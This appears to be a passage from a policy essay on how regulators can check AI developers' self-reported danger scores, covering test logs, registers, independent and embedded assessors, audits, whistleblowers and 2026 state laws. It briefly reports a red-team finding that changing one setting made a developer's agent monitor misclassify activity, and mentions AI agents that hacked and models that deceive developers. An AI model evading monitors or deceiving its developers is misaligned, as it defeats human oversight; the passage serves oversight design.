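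Each company may also prefer a measure that favours its own models. One could check this by calculating which developers would reach a perplexity limit first and whether another measure would change the order. The timing is not evidence either way, because Anthropic could have needed four days to prepare an honest technical reply or to work out how to protect its position.

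## What regulators and rivals can do to recover the information

A regulator that doubts a developer's score can find out what the developer did to produce it, collect evidence that the developer can't affect, or decide in advance how strongly to react to the score. Simply making the developer's own test more precise may increase the distortion. In the earlier example, halving the test's noise raised the distortion by a third.

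### Logs and registers of tests

A developer could keep a log of every test it runs, with the date, the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the reason for stopping. This would expose selective reporting and some kinds of weak elicitation. In the earlier example, a developer runs a test either once or twenty times, with equal probability, and publishes its highest score. If a regulator doesn't know how many runs there were, the remaining variance is nearly 60. Knowing the number of runs would reduce this to about 36 on average, and seeing every score would reduce it to about 27.

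The developer writes the log, so it could leave runs out. Requiring it to send the regulator a hash of the log every day would prevent it from secretly deleting entries later, but wouldn't ensure that it recorded every run. Records of computing use would help catch omissions, for example if the log listed 20 runs and the company's servers had carried out 2,000. The quality of the testers' effort is harder to record, because an entry showing that they spent 40 hours on a test doesn't show how hard they tried.

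Publishing full logs could also help attackers, because the transcript of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. A developer could instead publish the number of attempts and show the transcripts only to the regulator. Rivals and the public would then depend on the regulator's judgment.

The developer would describe each test in a register before running it, including how many attempts it will count and what result would indicate danger. Outsiders could then see, as they can with drug trials, which results are missing and whether the developer changed its measure of success. A register would also settle smaller questions, such as how OpenAI chooses 12 attempts out of 16.

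Red-teaming doesn't fit easily into a register, because good red-teamers follow up on surprises. So a register might cover only the tests that decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. It would also have to let developers amend their plans, with dated reasons, when new models make a test too easy.

The main drawback is that a developer required to reveal its results may decide not to run the test, like the developer in the earlier example that would test in private but not in public. A regulator could make the threshold tests compulsory, but a reluctant developer might then run them badly, which is a reason to have someone else run them.

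### Testers with their own access and budget

Outside testers choose their own tools and number of attempts, so they can reveal when a developer's tests didn't bring out a model's full abilities. Their results are useful even when nobody knows the developer's motives. But they need to test the same model customers get, and some early tests of Mythos Preview used a weaker version.

They also need funding. *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024) models an intermediary who controls a test and sells her services to the party that wants to influence a decision. She offers a menu of tests at different prices, designed to earn her as much as possible. The decision-maker must still find it worthwhile to follow the test's recommendation. Because the intermediary doesn't know each client's type, each client must also be willing to choose the test and price meant for it.

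As a simplified example, suppose 30% of models are safe and a regulator approves any model with at least a 50% chance of being safe. An accurate test would pass only the safe 30%. A tester could instead design one that passes every safe model and 43% of the unsafe ones. Then 60% of models would pass. Half of those would be safe, so the regulator would approve them all, even knowing exactly how the test worked. Developers would get twice as many approvals and would presumably pay more for the test.

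A regulator could prevent this by choosing the testers itself and paying them from a common fund. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants polluted less. The experiment introduced these changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

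Even testers with their own budget may depend on developers for access. If they publish an embarrassing result, the developer may not invite them to test its next model. A legal right of access would solve this, but more people could then leak or misuse a dangerous model.

### Assessors inside the developer

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers control the AI they use internally, but evaluators with the same access could also learn how staff choose tests and which results they set aside.

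In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, so it was much less likely to monitor them. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outside tester would probably have missed it.

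Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessments run continuously and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request for information. It could remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. The evaluators would then say whether the removals affected their conclusions.

Developers worry that assessors will learn trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising assessors, limiting what they can take out of the building and making them wait before joining a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Having assessors work on site can even be safer than giving them remote access to sensitive systems. A shortage of qualified assessors may be harder to overcome, because those who join an assessment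 have less time for other tests.

One option in the paper, an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators published their findings, could undermine the whole arrangement. If a developer withdrew, outsiders might be unable to tell whether it was hiding bad findings or had never been assessed, which is the problem in Dye's model. Announcing the start of every assessment would prevent this.

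Amodei and Altman have committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. This is some evidence of good faith, since a company with more to hide would risk more by agreeing. But as long as assessments are voluntary, cooperating exposes a company to bad publicity and lawsuits that it could avoid by refusing.

### Random audits and staff who report

A regulator that can't check every result can check a few thoroughly and at random. Suppose it audits a quarter of all tests. Each audit reveals any push and leads to a fine of 12 times what the distortion cost the developer. On average, distortion then costs four times as much, and the developer in the earlier example pushes its score by 1 point instead of 4. Audits also help when the regulator doesn't know developers' motives, because every developer pushes less. In the earlier example with moderately varied motives, the remaining variance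 falls from 60 to about 51.

Real audits will be less reliable, because two honest tests of the same model can give different scores. A fine based only on the gap between the developer's score and the auditor's would therefore punish bad luck. Auditors should also compare the developer's report with the developer's logs, preferably on an unannounced visit. Fines also have to be large enough to deter misreporting. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary of the state's new AI law, lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

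Employees can reveal things that aren't in the logs, such as a manager's instruction to stop testing before the model succeeded. If ten employees know about a hidden action and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. If only two know, the chance is about 10%. Protecting employees who report should raise these chances, but a company could respond by telling fewer people. Some reports will be mistaken, because an employee may see a test end early without knowing the good technical reason for it.

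California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects some employees who report dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. These limits matter because the people who notice a hidden testing choice may not work on the safety team. For example, an engineer who runs the computers might be the first to see that the company has deleted test results.

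### Several developers testing the same model

OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's models in 2025 and published the results. Regulators could make this a regular practice, using the same tasks each time. Suppose developers A and B each test both of their models and report these danger scores:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by A | 40 | 60 |
| Tested by B | 55 | 45 |

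Each developer finds its own model 15 points safer than its rival does, which suggests bias. The gap can't be because A's methods generally produce low scores, since A would then have given both models lower scores than B did. Developers also tend to know best how to bring out their own models' abilities, which should make their own models score higher. The scores don't show whether the developers are understating the danger of their own models or exaggerating the danger of their rival's. An independent test of either model would help to settle that.

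Developers might agree to go easy on each other, especially if there are only two or three of them. They might also share a blind spot, such as a kind of attack that none of them has thought of. A developer that tests a rival's unreleased model will also learn what the model can do, which may encourage the developer to copy the rival's approach.

### Giving the evidence less weight on purpose

In the earlier examples, audiences decided how much to trust a score after it arrived. Frankel and Kartik show that a decision-maker can make better decisions by committing in advance to trust the score less. Their argument applies when people differ in how much they distort the evidence.

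One of their numerical examples applies easily to danger scores. Suppose the regulator's prior has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the test has no noise. Developers push the score harder when the regulator gives it more weight. Some push it up and others down, and the average push is zero.

| Regulator's behaviour | Weight on the score | Standard deviation of the push | Average squared error |
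|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best weight after the score arrives, as developers expect | 0.68 | 6.8 | 31.8 |
| Commits to a lower weight and keeps to it | 0.59 | 5.9 | 28.9 |
| Promises the lower weight, then breaks the promise | 0.74 | 5.9 | 25.8 |

Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no direct harm, because weights close to the best one are nearly as good. But it makes every developer push less, which makes the score more informative.

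Once a score arrives, the regulator will be tempted to depart from the rule. Suppose the score is 70. Under the rule, the regulator should act as if the danger level were about 62. But it knows that the rule has discouraged distortion, so the score deserves more trust than usual, and the best estimate is about 65. Using that estimate would be more accurate this time. But if developers expected this, they would distort the score more, and the result would again be the one in the first row. The rule therefore has to be difficult to change, perhaps because it is part of a law.

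Frankel and Kartik's rule may also lead a regulator to ignore true warnings. If an honest developer's model has a danger level of 80, the regulator will act as if the level were about 68 under the rule, compared with just over 70 without it. A regulator that intervenes at 70 would therefore fail to act under the rule. The rule minimises the average squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but a regulator might reasonably worry more about missing a dangerous model.

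According to the theory, the regulator should discount company tests only moderately. If developers' motives are unrelated to how dangerous their models are, it should never reduce the tests' weight by more than about 21%. Ignoring all company tests would be far too extreme. Committing to a discount also brings little benefit when the test is noisy. In the earlier example where an independent test reduced the error from 60 to 36, the best commitment would reduce it only to about 59.

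The advice can reverse if the regulator wants more of the hidden action. Frankel and Kartik point out that a school might give a test more weight to make students study. Likewise, if developers want credit for powerful models, a regulator could give their scores more weight to encourage thorough elicitation.

A rival or a single investor usually can't gain from underreacting to what a developer reveals. The developer won't distort the signal less because one reader among many has become more sceptical, so that reader ends up with a worse estimate. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about banks that use credit scores and colleges that use exam results.

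*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) offers a way to resist the temptation. An intermediary sees several pieces of evidence, combines them using a rule it has committed to, and shows the decision-maker only the total. The rule underweights some pieces to discourage distortion and overweights others so that the total is right on average. The decision-maker would weight the pieces differently if he could see them, but he can't work them out from the total.

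A public testing institute could do this for AI by combining a developer's results with evidence that is harder to distort. Ball finds that the rule should reduce the weight on a piece of evidence by more when people vary more in how easily they can distort it. The reduction should also be larger when the undistorted evidence would be more informative, because people have most reason to distort the evidence that others would trust. Ball also cites a field experiment by Björkegren and colleagues in which a rule that accounted for manipulation outperformed one that didn't.

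A combined score leaves out details the regulator needs. A total of 65 doesn't show whether a model is good at hacking or at helping to make pathogens, and the two need different safeguards. The institute could describe the kind of danger without giving the separate scores, but the more it described, the easier it would be to undo its weighting.

### What the law requires in late 2026

California adopted SB 53 in 2025. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, borrows much of California's language, according to Wiley.

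New York will require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) doesn't list the number of attempts, the tools used or the tests omitted among the required disclosures. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that the model failed a biology test and that no outsiders took part.

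Other parts of the New York law may reveal more. A developer that removes sensitive information from a report must explain why and keep the original for five years, so an investigator could check it later. It must also publish and justify any important change to its safety framework within 30 days, which would make it harder to relax a threshold quietly. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A court might consider it misleading to publish the best of 27 results without mentioning the other 26.

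Both states also require large developers to send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. New York exempts the summaries from public-records requests, which protects sensitive findings but also keeps them from rivals and the public.

The duty to report incidents has gaps. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours. But SB 53 didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's definition of an incident could have a similar gap, because it mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or else a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

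Neither state makes developers submit to independent tests. A new California law creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors, and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September the governor asked state agencies to make recommendations by 16 November on mandatory verification and embedded auditors. Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, as Charnock and colleagues note. But the audit checks compliance with the law, and a developer might comply while using weak tests.

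The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about who does the testing. It requires signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. Developers that haven't signed aren't bound by that clause.

The United Kingdom relies on AISI, which has the expertise to test models but began without legal power to demand access to them. AISI was able to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic cooperated. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, and outsiders might not know that AISI had asked.

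New York may be able to fill some of the gaps in its law without another vote, because the new state office that will receive developers' reports can add requirements. The office could make developers state how many attempts they made, which version of the model they tested and which planned tests they never finished. Charges on large developers will fund the office, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.
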